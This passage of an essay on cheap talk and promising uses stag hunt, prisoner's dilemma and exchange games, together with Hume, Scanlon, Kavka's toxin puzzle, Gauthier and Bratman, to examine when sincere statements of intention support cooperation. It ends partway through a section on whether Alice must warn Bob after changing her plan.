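Demichelis and Weibull give an example that falls exactly on the boundary. Two players say only "hi", which commits them to nothing, and each then hunts stag with probability 7/8. Each expects a payoff of 7.875 from hunting either stag or hare, so neither can gain by changing what they hunt. Neither can gain by changing their message either, because the other player would respond to anything but "hi", even "stag", by hunting hare. This makes it an equilibrium. If players never lied, hunting hare in response to "stag" would be a mistake, because a player who says "stag" plans to hunt stag and the other would do better to join in.

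Silence doesn't always give the speaker away. Farrell and Rabin describe a job candidate, Sally, who knows which of two jobs needs doing. The employer, Rayco, can hire her for one of the jobs or as a manager who decides for herself. The payoffs, with Sally's first, are:

| | Hired for job 1 | Hired for job 2 | Hired as manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Job 1 needs doing** | 2, 5 | 1, −2 | 3, 3 |
| **Job 2 needs doing** | 1, −2 | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

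If Sally reveals which job is the right one, Rayco will hire her for it and she will get 2. Whichever job it is, she would rather be the manager and get 3, so she says, "I won't tell you." Rayco can't infer anything from this, because she would have said it in either case. If Rayco thinks the two jobs are equally likely to be the right one, it expects to get 1.5 from picking one of them and 3 from hiring her as manager, so it hires her as manager. There is also an equilibrium in which she reveals the job, but Farrell and Rabin find it implausible, because Rayco would have to treat even a refusal to answer as naming one of the jobs.

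An honest speaker's silence is informative when people with good news would have wanted to share it. In the stag hunt, Bob usually wants Alice to know if he plans to hunt stag, but not if he plans to hunt hare, so his silence suggests hare. Sally can keep her secret because she wants to keep it whatever the truth is.

### Susan has nothing useful to say

In the prisoner's dilemma, low effort pays Susan 1 more than high effort, whatever Roberto does. If she is self-interested and has thought about the game, she plans to put in low effort. She can't sincerely say that she will work hard, so she gives Roberto no assurance. Both choose low effort and get 6 each, as they would if they couldn't talk or were both known to be liars.

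Now suppose Susan hasn't thought it through and honestly plans to work hard. She tells Roberto so, and he believes her completely. If she keeps to her plan, he gets 7 by working hard and 8 by slacking. Slacking is therefore his best choice even with no chance of revision, so there is no tolerable rate of revision to calculate. Her honesty gives him no reason to cooperate, and if she works hard while he slacks, she gets 5.

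Susan could try to encourage Roberto without stating an intention. Ellingsen and Östling credit the economist Roger Myerson with the point that cheap talk can convey what a speaker wants the listener to do as well as what she intends to do. But Susan could sincerely say "Please work hard" whether or not she planned to work, since Roberto's effort is worth 2 to her either way. The same is true of "We'd both be better off if we worked hard." Roberto will notice that she hasn't said she will cooperate.

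What he learns from her evasion depends on how well he knew her. If he was already certain that she was self-interested, he expected low effort and learns nothing new. If he thought she might like to work hard alongside a hard-working partner, her evasion is bad news, because such a person who expected him to work hard could have said that she would too.

Honest talk can do more in Susan and Roberto's repeated dilemma, which is a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3. Susan can sincerely say, "I'll work hard for as long as you do." If Roberto believes her and expects her to keep to this plan, he does better by adopting it too. He can tolerate a chance of up to one in three that she has switched to always slacking. The prospect of future rounds makes the plan worthwhile for Susan, and Roberto knows she has adopted it because she is honest.

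### Why Laura cannot say that she will pay

In the exchange game, Laura may be unable to give a sincere assurance that she will pay, though that seems to be just what she and Claudia need.

The philosopher David Gauthier examined this problem in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) with a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and both would do better by harvesting together than alone. The farmer whose crops ripen first needs help now and could return it later. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he is indifferent to his neighbour. Once he has been helped, returning the help will take effort and bring him no benefit.

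Gauthier supposes that this farmer is a poor deceiver and his neighbour a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance will work. To give one, the farmer has to intend to return the help and believe that he will. He can't believe this if he knows that he will have no good reason to return it and that he acts on his reasons. He then has to harvest alone, even though he would gladly give help in return for receiving it.

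Laura is in the same position if she foresees that she will keep the money, so she says nothing. Claudia infers Laura's intention from her silence and keeps her goods, and they end up with 2 each. If Laura had a reputation for lying, she could say she would hand over the money, but Claudia wouldn't believe her and they would also end up with 2 each. Laura's honesty protects Claudia from being cheated but doesn't increase their gains from trade.

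A less thoughtful Laura might sincerely say that she will pay. Claudia needs to be at least 2/3 sure of being paid, so delivering is worthwhile if no more than one such Laura in three changes her mind. The hunters can tolerate less risk of a change of mind than Claudia can, but Laura is much more likely to change hers. A hunter who trusts his partner has no reason to leave the stag, because he would lose 1 by leaving. Laura gains 2 by keeping the money, even if she has no doubts about Claudia. If Claudia knows that Laura is self-interested and will look at her payoffs again once the goods arrive, she should expect Laura to change her mind.

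Gauthier thinks this farmer is reasoning badly and should compare whole courses of action instead of judging each action when its time comes. Laura gets 2 if she says nothing, and 3 if she sincerely assures Claudia that she will pay and then pays. She would get 5 if she sincerely assured Claudia and then kept the money, but she can't choose that course of action, because she has to intend to pay for her assurance to be sincere. The best course she can choose therefore includes paying, and Gauthier concludes that she has a reason to pay when the time comes.

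If Laura reasons like this, and Claudia knows it, a sincere statement is enough to make the exchange work. But Laura then differs from the player this analysis began with, who takes the 5 when it is in front of her. The objection to her reasoning is that she does better at that moment by keeping the money, whatever she planned. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that Gauthier fails to show that a rational intention makes the later action rational. Gauthier himself allows that a person who gave a sincere assurance may reasonably change her mind if she misjudged the situation, if it has changed in a way she didn't expect, or if her values have shifted.

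### "I will if you will"

People who don't want to go first often make conditional statements, such as "I'll hunt stag if you do." This is true of every self-interested hunter. Even if Bob is about to hunt hares, he would hunt stag if he were sure that Alice would, so he can honestly say it. Alice learns nothing about what he will hunt, even though the statement sounds like a step towards cooperation.

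Bob could instead make his plan depend on what Alice says, since he can't see what she does. "I'll hunt stag if you say that you'll hunt stag" works well if she replies "I'll hunt stag." She can say this sincerely because she knows that her reply meets his condition and that he now plans to hunt stag too.

The offer "I'll hunt stag if you say that you will" works less well if both players make it at once. Neither has said outright that they will hunt stag, so neither condition is literally met, and both may hunt hare without having said anything insincere. Demichelis and Weibull note in a footnote that it isn't clear what two people who exchange such messages will do. They suspect that most English speakers would understand each other to mean stag, although this doesn't follow from the logic of the sentence.

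They also give a wording that avoids the circle: "I will hunt stag if you also send this message." If both players send it, both conditions are met and, since neither lies, both now plan to hunt stag. If only one sends it, that player is free to hunt hare. Bob can send this message without being 7/8 sure beforehand that Alice will join him, as a plain "stag" would require. He only needs to be 7/8 sure that she will join him if she sends the same message. Once both have sent it, they are in the same position as any two hunters who have sincerely said "stag", and the limit of one revision in eight applies.

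When both players speak at the same time in Ellingsen and Östling's model, a one-step player intends to hunt whichever animal the other announces. She can't predict which it will be, so she announces one at random. If Alice says "stag" and Bob says "hare", she goes after hares and he goes after the stag. Two one-step players miss each other like this half the time. Players who never lie wouldn't do this, because neither plans to hunt a particular animal and so neither could announce one. They could truthfully say "I'll hunt whatever you hunt", and then one of them would have to choose.

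Better wording doesn't help Susan and Roberto. To sincerely send "I will work hard if you also send this message", Susan would have to plan to work hard once Roberto's matching message arrived. She knows she would then get 8 by slacking and 7 by working hard, so she can't. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that one player can solve the dilemma with a conditional commitment to cooperate if and only if the other does. If Susan were bound in this way, Roberto would get 7 by working hard and 6 by slacking, so he would work hard. The condition she couldn't sincerely state works as a commitment because she can no longer slack once he has met it.

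Laura's natural offer is also conditional: "I'll pay if you deliver." It isn't circular, and Claudia can visibly meet the condition by handing over the goods. But if Laura has thought ahead, she knows she would keep the money once she had the goods, so she can't honestly make the offer.

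## Whether a slight dislike of lying is enough

Most people can lie, but many prefer to tell the truth when it serves them just as well. Demichelis and Weibull answered Aumann with a model of such people, in which a population of hunters ends up hunting stag. In a comment on *Language, meaning and games*, Heller (2014) showed that this result depends on a technical feature of the preference for honesty.

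### A preference that only breaks ties

In the model, both players send a message at the same time, read each other's message and then act. Everyone agrees on which actions each message allows, and the language includes both exact messages such as "stag" and the noncommittal "I promise nothing". A player who does something their message doesn't allow counts as dishonest, even a hunter who sincerely says "stag" and then changes his mind.

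Players care first about their material payoff, so they would lie for any gain, however small. Honesty affects their choice only when two actions would bring exactly the same payoff, and then they take the more honest one. Economists call this a lexicographic preference, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

Suppose that Alice and Bob slightly dislike lying, but both say "stag" and then hunt hare. Neither gains anything by lying, so each would rather have said "hare", and this can't be an equilibrium. But if a lie would persuade Alice, Bob would gain by it and tell it. It is still an equilibrium for both to say "hare", or to promise nothing, and then hunt hare, so a slight dislike of lying isn't enough by itself to get them to hunt stag.

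### How a few newcomers can take over

Demichelis and Weibull therefore ask which equilibria would last in a large population where people repeatedly meet in random pairs and strategies that earn more become more common. Earnings include only material payoffs. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has adopted it, any small group that plays differently earns less than the rest. Demichelis and Weibull apply this idea to sets of equilibria, because many equilibria differ only in how people would respond to messages that nobody sends.

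The result covers symmetric two-player games in which the best reply to any action is to match it, and one equilibrium is better for both players than all the others. In these games, only the best outcome is evolutionarily stable. In Aumann's game, that outcome is both players hunting stag.

To see why, start with a population in which everyone says "hare", hunts hare and earns 7. A few newcomers say "stag", hunt stag with anyone who also says it, and hunt hare with everyone else. They earn 7 when they meet the old residents and 9 when they meet each other. If they are 1% of the population, they average 7.02 while the residents average 7, so their numbers grow. The economist Arthur Robson described this kind of signal in 1990 as a "secret handshake".

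Some populations would punish an unfamiliar message. In the earlier example where everyone says "hi", anyone who says something else finds their partner hunting hare. But while everyone says "hi", nobody has to carry out this punishment, so members can abandon it without losing anything. The population can drift until seven in eight members hunt stag whatever message they hear. Newcomers who say "stag" then earn 7.875 on average from the residents and 9 from each other.

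The handshake works only if some message is not already in use. Robson assumed an unused message, but Demichelis and Weibull derive its existence from the preference for honesty. Suppose a population in equilibrium used every message. Some people would be saying "I promise nothing", which can never be dishonest. All the messages in use must earn the same payoff, so anyone whose message sometimes made them dishonest would switch to promising nothing. Everyone who said "stag" would therefore hunt stag, and everyone who said "hare" would hunt hare. But some of the people who said "stag" would meet people who said "hare", and would hunt stag alone for 0 when hunting hare would have earned them 7. They would do better to break their word, so in any equilibrium at least one message must be unused.

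The proof doesn't use the preference for honesty in any other way, and the preference doesn't even make people honest. In one equilibrium with the stable outcome, everyone says "hare", hunts stag on hearing "hare", and hunts hare on hearing anything else. They all lie and earn 9, while anyone who said "stag" instead would earn at most 7. This equilibrium would be impossible if players never lied. Demichelis and Weibull compare the players to two friends who jokingly agree to meet at the bad restaurant when both know they are going to the good one.

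If only one player in each pair speaks, and chance decides which, the stable outcome is the one the speaker likes best. In the stag hunt, both players still hunt stag, but other games can turn out worse. Demichelis and Weibull give an example with two equilibria. The first is worth 3 to the speaker and 1 to the listener, and the second is worth 2 to the speaker and 6 to the listener. The population settles on the first, so people average 2 when they could average 4. Newcomers can't change this, because a speaker can't tell whether a silent listener is another newcomer.

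### Heller's three restaurants

Heller's counterexample is a game with three actions, which we can think of as restaurants. Two players who eat together each get 3 at restaurant A, 2 at B and 1 at C, and players who eat apart get nothing. There are four messages, one naming each restaurant and one promising nothing. Each player picks a message at random. Two players who send the same message go to C, and any other pair goes to B. Messages match a quarter of the time, so players average 1.75, although they could all get 3 by eating together at A.

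If lying carries no penalty, this arrangement is stable. All the messages are already in use, so newcomers have no spare one by which to recognise each other. Anyone who goes to a different restaurant eats alone. A group that favours one message will match more often, and so eat at C more often.

A preference for honesty that only breaks ties would upset the arrangement. Nobody ever goes to A, so everyone who says "A" is lying, and they could earn just as much by promising nothing. So they all stop saying "A", and newcomers can then say "A" to find each other and eat there.

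Now suppose that people weigh the cost of a lie against their payoff, and that a lie costs 0.04. Some people stop saying "A", but as the message gets rarer, those who still use it match less often and eat at B more often. Their better dinners soon make up for the cost of lying. With Heller's formulas, the population settles at roughly these figures:

| Message | Share sending it | Average payoff from dinner | Chance of lying | Payoff after lying cost |
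|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I promise nothing" | 27% | 1.73 | 0% | 1.73 |
| "A" | 23% | 1.77 | 100% | 1.73 |
| "B" | 26% | 1.74 | 26% | 1.73 |
| "C" | 24% | 1.76 | 76% | 1.73 |

All four messages are still in use, and nobody eats at A. Heller proves that a stable arrangement like this exists for any sufficiently small cost of lying. More generally, every strategy that is stable when lying is costless has a close counterpart that is stable when lying has a small cost.

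Heller also points out that the original result does not depend on honesty in particular. If one message were slightly harder to pronounce, and people cared about this only to break ties, they would stop using it and the best outcome would again be the only stable one.

Heller argues that a population can stay close to a state that a tie-breaking preference rules out as an equilibrium. This is a reply to the objection that evolution responds only to material payoffs, so people's dislike of lying could be a pure tie-breaker. Suppose hawks and doves earn equal payoffs when there are as many of one as of the other, and everyone would rather be a hawk if the payoffs were equal. An even split is then not an equilibrium, because any dove would want to switch. But each switch makes hawks more common and so less successful, which pushes the population back towards an even split. The restaurant arrangement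 can survive in the same way.

I think Heller's objection succeeds. Someone who finds lying mildly unpleasant might lie for a large sum but tell the truth when a lie would gain only a penny, whereas someone who prefers honesty only as a tie-breaker would lie for the penny.

The objection matters less for the stag hunt, which has only two actions. Heller cites earlier work showing that, with two actions and many messages, every stable outcome is close to the best one even if players don't mind lying. For example, hunters who choose among 100 messages at random and hunt hare only when their messages match would average 8.98. A slight dislike of lying adds little to this, since the result comes mostly from newcomers being able to recognize each other. None of these effects help Alice if she meets Bob only once.

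In Ellingsen and Östling's model of a single meeting, two players who each reason at least two steps ahead will hunt stag, whether one or both of them speak. Talk would have no effect if players had no preference for honesty. This preference is also a tie-breaker, but Ellingsen and Östling say the results would be largely the same if people put a positive value on honesty. The reasoning starts from an imagined player who doesn't understand the game and so sees nothing to gain from lying. Even the slightest dislike of lying makes that player truthful, which gives others a reason to listen. A slight dislike can therefore be enough, provided people really do reason in this limited way.

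### How much a lie would have to cost

A slight dislike won't stop a lie that pays well. These are the gains from lying in the three games, if the hearer believes the lie, cooperates because of it and would otherwise not have cooperated:

| Lie | Gain over admitting the plan | Gain over doing as one said |
|---|---|---|
| Bob says "stag" and hunts hare | 1 (8 instead of 7) | −1 (8 instead of 9) |
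| Susan says "high effort" and slacks | 2 (8 instead of 6) | 1 (8 instead of 7) |
| Laura says "I'll pay" and keeps the money | 3 (5 instead of 2) | 2 (5 instead of 3) |

If lying lowers Bob's payoff by more than 1, he won't say "stag" when he plans to hunt hare, and Alice can take his statement as proof of his plan. For Susan, the reduction has to exceed 2. Her lie works only if Roberto would rather work hard than slack when his partner works hard.

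These thresholds are sharp because each player has only two actions. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studies lies of any size. A sender knows a fact, represented by a number between 0 and 1, and wants the receiver to think the number is higher than it is. Each further exaggeration costs the sender more than the last. In the equilibria that Kartik examines, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver allows for it, so a sender who told the truth would seem to have a lower number than they did. The receiver can still work out low numbers from the senders' claims, but can't tell the senders with the highest numbers apart. Raising the cost of lying brings their claims closer to the truth, but no finite cost lets the receiver work out every sender's number. A speaker who had to say how hard she planned to work might exaggerate in the same way, though Kartik's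 senders report facts rather than plans.

A cost of lying also does nothing about revision. If Bob feels bad only about insincere statements, he can say "stag", mean it and change his mind for free, and Alice still has to be 7/8 sure that he won't. Suppose instead that going back on his word costs him *k*, whatever Alice does. After saying "stag", he will hunt it if

9*p* ≥ 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) − *k*, or *p* ≥ (7 − *k*)/8.

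With a cost of 1, he has to be 75 per cent sure of Alice, and with a cost of 3, 50 per cent.

Miettinen, in *Promises and Conventions*, treats guilt as this kind of loss, and an agreement holds if the guilt from breaking it is at least as large as the gain. But Miettinen assumes that people feel no guilt about breaking an agreement if the other person breaks it too. Bob then loses *k* by deserting only if Alice is at her post, and the threshold becomes 7/(8 + *k*). If *k* is 3, the threshold falls only to about 64 per cent, and no amount of guilt would make Bob wait if he were sure Alice would desert.

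Miettinen also assumes that guilt stays the same or increases as the harm to the other person grows. Deserting a faithful hunter lowers her payoff by 9, while slacking lowers a hard-working partner's payoff by only 2, so guilt may protect cooperation better in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma.

Susan and Roberto can also avoid committing themselves by saying nothing. Suppose that either of them would lose more than 1 by going back on "I'll put in high effort", so that anyone who says it will do it. If Roberto says it, Susan gets 8 by keeping quiet and slacking, and 7 by saying it too. If he doesn't say it, he slacks, and she gets 6 by keeping quiet and 5 by speaking. Either way she does better to keep quiet, however much she hates to break her word. The conditional wording "I'll work hard if you also send this message" solves this, because both work hard and get 7 if both send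 it, and both slack and get 6 otherwise.

*Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* (Heller and Sturrock, 2020) finds a similar problem when effort can take any value from 0 to 1. Each partner's return is the product of their two efforts, minus a deduction for effort, and each does best by working slightly less hard than the other. Before they start, both promise a level of effort. Falling short of a promise is unpleasant, and more so the larger the gap. If both partners mind this very little, their promises have no effect and neither works. If both mind it a great deal, each promises less than the other so as to be free to do less, and again neither works. They both promise the maximum, and deliver most of it, only if they moderately dislike breaking promises and the deduction for effort is small enough.

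In Heller and Sturrock's model, this moderate dislike is also evolutionarily stable, because people who have it earn more from one another than people with a stronger or weaker dislike would. But Heller and Sturrock assume that, before either partner makes a promise, each can see how much the other minds breaking one.

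## Why stating an intention is not yet promising

People who hate to break a promise will often readily change a plan, even after telling others about it. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, gives the example of Jacob, who is about to finish high school while his country is at war. His father is losing sleep over the thought that Jacob might enlist. Jacob could promise not to, but instead he explains why he doesn't want to: he objects to the way his country is fighting, he gets shin splints, and he has met the love of his life, with whom he plans to go to university and work for pacifism. He means all of it, and it reassures his father. Then the relationship ends, Jacob discovers that the enemy is worse than his own side, he hears of boots that would protect his legs, and a friend dies in the fighting. As he gets ready to enlist, he is relieved that he never promised not to.

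Jacob can drop a plan by himself, whereas only his father could have released him from a promise. He may still have reasons to stay at home, such as his father's anguish, but Lewinsohn argues that these come from the harm he would do by leaving or from their relationship, not from what he said.

The distinction is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle praised the man who loves truth and tells it even where nothing is at stake, while Roman jurists such as Cicero and Gaius recognised a specific duty to keep promises. In Roman law, one party could create an obligation by answering the other's formal question, "Do you solemnly promise?", in matching words. This took both parties, whereas a person can state an intention alone.

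### Hume's mind-readers

A promise seems to create a duty simply because the speaker wills it. In *Of the Obligation of Promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume asked what act of the mind could do this. Resolving to do something can't, because a resolution alone never obliges anyone. Wanting to do it isn't the answer either, because people can bind themselves to things they openly dislike. Hume also ruled out willing the action, because the action still lies in the future. That leaves willing the obligation itself, which he thought absurd because he held that obligations depend on our feelings of approval and disapproval, and we can't change those at will.

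Hume concluded that promises are a human invention. He argued that two people who knew nothing of society could not make one, even if they could read each other's thoughts. Each would know exactly what the other had resolved to do, but neither would be obliged to follow through.

Society supplies what is missing by giving certain words a special use. Anyone who says "I promise" expresses a resolution and also accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if they fail. At first people keep promises out of self-interest, and later come to feel that breaking them is wrong. Self-interest alone would lead Laura to pay Claudia only if being trusted in future were worth more to her than the 2 she would gain by keeping the money. In John Rawls's version, as Liberman (2020) summarises it, a person who breaks a promise free-rides on a valuable practice that others keep up. This holds even if the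 person is never caught.

On either version, a bare statement of intention creates no duty to act, because the speaker hasn't used the practice. It can be difficult to tell when someone has, since, as Lewinsohn points out, "I will" can amount to a promise in the right setting. "I'll hunt stag" might therefore be a promise among hunters who customarily treat it as one. If the statement isn't a promise, any duty to warn the hearer or compensate them for their loss must have another source, such as a general duty not to cause harm that one could easily prevent.

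Hume also noticed that a man who says "I promise" while secretly intending not to keep his word is still bound, unless he is obviously joking or doesn't know what the words mean. Sincerely stating an intention, by contrast, does not bind him.

### Scanlon and the value of assurance

Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts accounts like these with the view that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Scanlon developed his own account of this second kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The book contains several principles about leading other people to expect things, and some are more demanding for the speaker than others.

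Lee (2010), in *Scanlon's Principle M*, reproduces Scanlon's principle against manipulation. Under this principle, Laura may not get Claudia to deliver by leading her to expect payment if Laura does not intend to pay and can foresee that Claudia will suffer a significant loss. A player who never lies can't break this principle by what she says about her plans. Laura also doesn't break it if she sincerely says she will pay but later changes her mind and keeps the money.

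Another principle is that a speaker who has led someone to rely on her, and can see that this will cause them a loss, has to take reasonable steps to prevent it. She can do this by acting as they expect, but also by warning them in time or compensating them.

Scanlon's Principle F, for fidelity, requires more. Suppose that Alice deliberately leads Bob to expect that she will do something unless he agrees to her not doing it. She knows that he wants to be assured of this, she means to assure him, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Then she must do it, unless he releases her or she has some special justification. Pomona College's lecture notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) use Scanlon's example of a man with an embarrassing secret to explain why a warning isn't enough. The man asks you to promise not to tell his secret. He would have acted the same way without your promise,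 so he has no losses from relying on you, but he wanted to be sure that you wouldn't tell.

None of these conditions requires using the word "promise". If Alice tells Bob "I'm going to hunt stag" to reassure him, and both know that is why she said it, she seems to meet most of the conditions and perhaps all. If Bob merely overheard the remark, she would not be obliged to hunt stag, though she might have to warn him if she knew he was counting on it.

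Jacob is Lewinsohn's counterexample. He too openly set out to reassure someone, yet he doesn't seem to owe it to his father to stay at home. A defender of Scanlon could say that Jacob led his father to expect only that he wouldn't enlist unless his reasons changed. Lewinsohn answers that Jacob was trying to stop his father worrying, which required his father to believe that he wouldn't enlist at all. The defence would also have an absurd consequence for promises. A promise reassures only people who assume that the speaker will keep it. If such assumptions became part of what the speaker had undertaken, then if Jacob had promised, he would be obliged not to enlist unless he broke his promise. However, Jacob never offered his father any say in the matter, and Lewinsohn then examines whether the clause about the hearer's consent might excuse him.

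The philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raise a different objection, that Scanlon's account is circular. In the exchange game, Claudia can feel assured of payment only if she thinks Laura will have a reason to pay. If that reason is Laura's obligation, and Laura is obliged only because Claudia feels assured, then the assurance and the obligation each depend on the other. The stag hunt doesn't raise this problem, because if Bob expects Alice to believe him, he already has a reason to hunt stag. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this charge but objects that his theory wrongly leaves some people unable to make binding promises. The theory does seem to exclude a speaker whom nobody believes, since her words assure no one.

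Claudia's protection depends on which duty Laura has. Suppose the payoffs are sums of money, and Laura sincerely says she will pay but then keeps everything. Claudia has 0 instead of the 2 she would have had by not trading. If Laura has to compensate her for that loss, Claudia is back at 2 and Laura ends up with 3, the same as if she had paid in the first place. Claudia gets the 3 she was hoping for only if Laura has a duty to perform, or to compensate her as fully as performance would.

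### A million dollars for an intention

Laura has a reason to pay when the time comes if she cares about what she owes people. If she is purely self-interested, she has no such reason, and *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) shows why she may be unable even to intend to pay.

A billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

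The million dollars is harder to get than it looks, because if you plan tonight to change your mind tomorrow, you don't intend to drink the toxin. You might decide to go through with it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking won't affect it. You can see this now, so you expect not to drink it.

Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests giving yourself a separate reason to drink. You could promise someone who would never release you, or arrange that if you don't drink, your assets go to your least favourite political party or a hitman kills you. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids all such arrangements. A promise to yourself won't help unless you are unusual in never releasing yourself from one.

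According to Kavka, we intend to do things based on our reasons for doing them. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. You can't form an intention just because you would be rewarded for having it, any more than you can form a belief that way.

In the exchange game, the goods replace the million dollars, paying replaces drinking, and the honesty of a Laura who never lies replaces the brain scanner. Kavka's explanation is therefore also why she can't say "I'll pay" if she has thought ahead.

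Laura's case differs from the toxin case because Claudia loses her goods if Laura doesn't pay, while nobody suffers if you don't drink the toxin. If Laura promises to pay and takes promises seriously, she can foresee from the start that she will have a reason to pay, so she can sincerely intend to. This is why Kavka's contract has to forbid promises to other people.

### Gauthier's test for keeping an assurance

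Some philosophers argue that even self-interested people can escape this problem. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters from Kavka's conclusion. Gauthier thinks Laura should judge whole courses of action, which would lead her to pay. He says she gives Claudia an "assurance", which is more than a stated intention but less than a promise. He uses this term because he wants to settle what is rational without appealing to morality.

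Gauthier doesn't think people should honour every assurance they give. His test is whether you can still expect to do better by honouring the assurance than if you had never given one. Suppose you sincerely tell a friend that you will meet her tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for a crucial interview. She would hardly mind if you didn't turn up, and Gauthier thinks it rational not to. Now suppose you offer $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. Once you have it, you may wish you had offered less, but Gauthier thinks you should still pay the $100 if the thing is worth that much to you.

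Laura passes easily, because paying leaves her with 3 and saying nothing would have left her with 2. If the cost of paying rose enough to leave her with less than 2, she could keep the money. Claudia can therefore rely on Laura to pay despite ordinary temptation, but not if the cost rises that much.

In the stag hunt, the test also makes hunters slower to abandon the stag. Suppose that without any talk both would have hunted hare and got 7. Artemis says "stag", then begins to doubt that Calliope will hunt stag too. An ordinary maximiser would switch to hare as soon as *p*, her confidence that Calliope will hunt stag, dropped below 7/8. Artemis, following Gauthier, compares the 9*p* she can expect from hunting stag with the 7 she would have had if she had said nothing, so she switches only if *p* drops below 7/9, or about 78 per cent. At 80 per cent, she still hunts stag as she said she would,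 while an ordinary maximiser would hunt hare.

Gauthier accepts that his view means drinking the toxin. He asks you to imagine that the donor would accept a mechanical guarantee, in which you spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a timer releases the toxin in the morning. You would probably agree to this for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational to simply decide to drink, which gets you the million without the miserable night. But the straps would work even on someone who wanted to refuse in the morning, whereas deciding to drink leaves you able to refuse. So his imagined opponent grants that forming the intention would be worthwhile, if you could do it, but still denies that drinking is rational.

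MacIntosh (2022) argues that Gauthier's theory approves the same actions as the ordinary theory, and so fails in its aim of making assurances rational. According to MacIntosh, a theory can succeed only if it requires people to revise their aims first, so that carrying out the intention serves the new aim. On this view, Laura would have to start wanting something that paying Claudia achieves. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) also criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's solutions.

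### When to think again

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman says people should be somewhat reluctant to reconsider their plans, but not too reluctant. He starts from the fact that people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others. Someone who reconsidered every decision whenever she learned something new would get little done. Suppose you decide to go to the theatre instead of a concert, then arrive to find that the tickets cost more than you expected. It can be reasonable to go in without thinking it over, even if you would have chosen the concert had you stopped to think.

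People rarely decide whether to reconsider a plan. They mostly follow habits, which Bratman judges by how well they serve a person over the long run. Part of the benefit is social. Someone who knows that you don't lightly drop a lunch plan will be more willing to make such plans with you and to go out of their way to keep them.

Bratman limits the habit, drawing on J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule-utilitarians. Smart argued that if the only point of a rule is its good results, it is superstitious to follow it when breaking it would plainly do more good. Bratman therefore holds that you should reconsider a plan when it is obvious that you would do better to drop it, even allowing for the trouble of rethinking, unless you have reason to distrust your own judgement.

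This limit affects the two games differently. If Artemis remembers that Calliope glanced at some hare tracks, she can't be sure what the glance meant, so she may go to her post out of sensible habit, without recalculating. But keeping the money obviously pays Laura better, so she doesn't follow the habit. Bratman likewise agrees with Kavka that you should not drink the toxin, since by the afternoon it will be obvious that drinking brings you nothing but pain.

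McClennen argues that Bratman's own reasons support a stronger conclusion than Bratman draws. He says your self this evening and your self tomorrow afternoon have a coordination problem, and a policy of sticking to such plans would solve it and win you the million. Bratman replies that this is what Smart criticized as rule-worship. He tentatively makes an exception for artificial intelligence, because people who design a planning machine can build in whichever strategy works best in the long run, perhaps McClennen's, without having to justify each act by its results. It is not obvious that this exception would apply to a machine that reflected on its own reasons as people do.

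Bratman's later "No-Regret" theory gives a role to regret. In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts describes it as an alternative to both always following one's present ranking and always staying resolute. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds it a compelling answer to the toxin puzzle. You won't regret leaving the toxin alone, but someone who resolves to have one glass of wine at a party and has six probably will regret it. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) adds that people may care about governing their own lives over time, and that this can give them a reason to keep to the one glass, though other concerns may outweigh it. Laura could have a reason of this kind to pay, but it would be about how she wants to live, and Claudia could neither insist on it nor release her from it.

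### Promising what one may fail to do

Some intentions are hard to carry out even for people who see every reason to. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, imagines a couple at their wedding who know the divorce rate and have no evidence that they differ from other couples. If they believe they will stay together for life, they believe it against the evidence. If they don't believe it, Marušić argues, they can't sincerely promise it, because "I promise to" means the same as "I will, I promise", and nobody can sincerely say "I will" without believing it.

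A smoker who has decided to quit faces the same problem. Most ex-smokers try several times before they succeed, often eight or ten. The smoker may intend to quit while expecting to fail, but Marušić thinks that anyone who says "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail" has not seriously decided.

One response to evidence that you might fail is to promise less, or not to promise at all. Marušić instead argues that you should believe you will succeed, as long as it is rational to make the decision or promise and doing the thing is up to you. You decide what to do by weighing the reasons for doing it, and your belief about what you will do should rest on those reasons too. The wedding photographer can't decide whether the couple stays married, so he or she should go by the divorce rate.

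In a stag hunt, Alice is in the photographer's position. Suppose Bob intends to stay at his post, but he also intended to on each of his last ten hunts and wandered off on three of them. Marušić's argument may entitle him to believe that he will stay this time, and to say so. Unless Alice has some reason to think today is different, she should still put the chance that he stays at about 70 per cent and hunt hare. His sincere confidence doesn't replace his record as evidence, so he would help her more by telling her his record as well.

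### Telling the other hunter

Suppose Alice sincerely says "stag" but then decides to hunt hare, while she can still tell Bob before he chooses. She hasn't lied, and she asserts nothing by keeping quiet, so a rule that forbids only insincere statements allows her to hunt hare without warning him.

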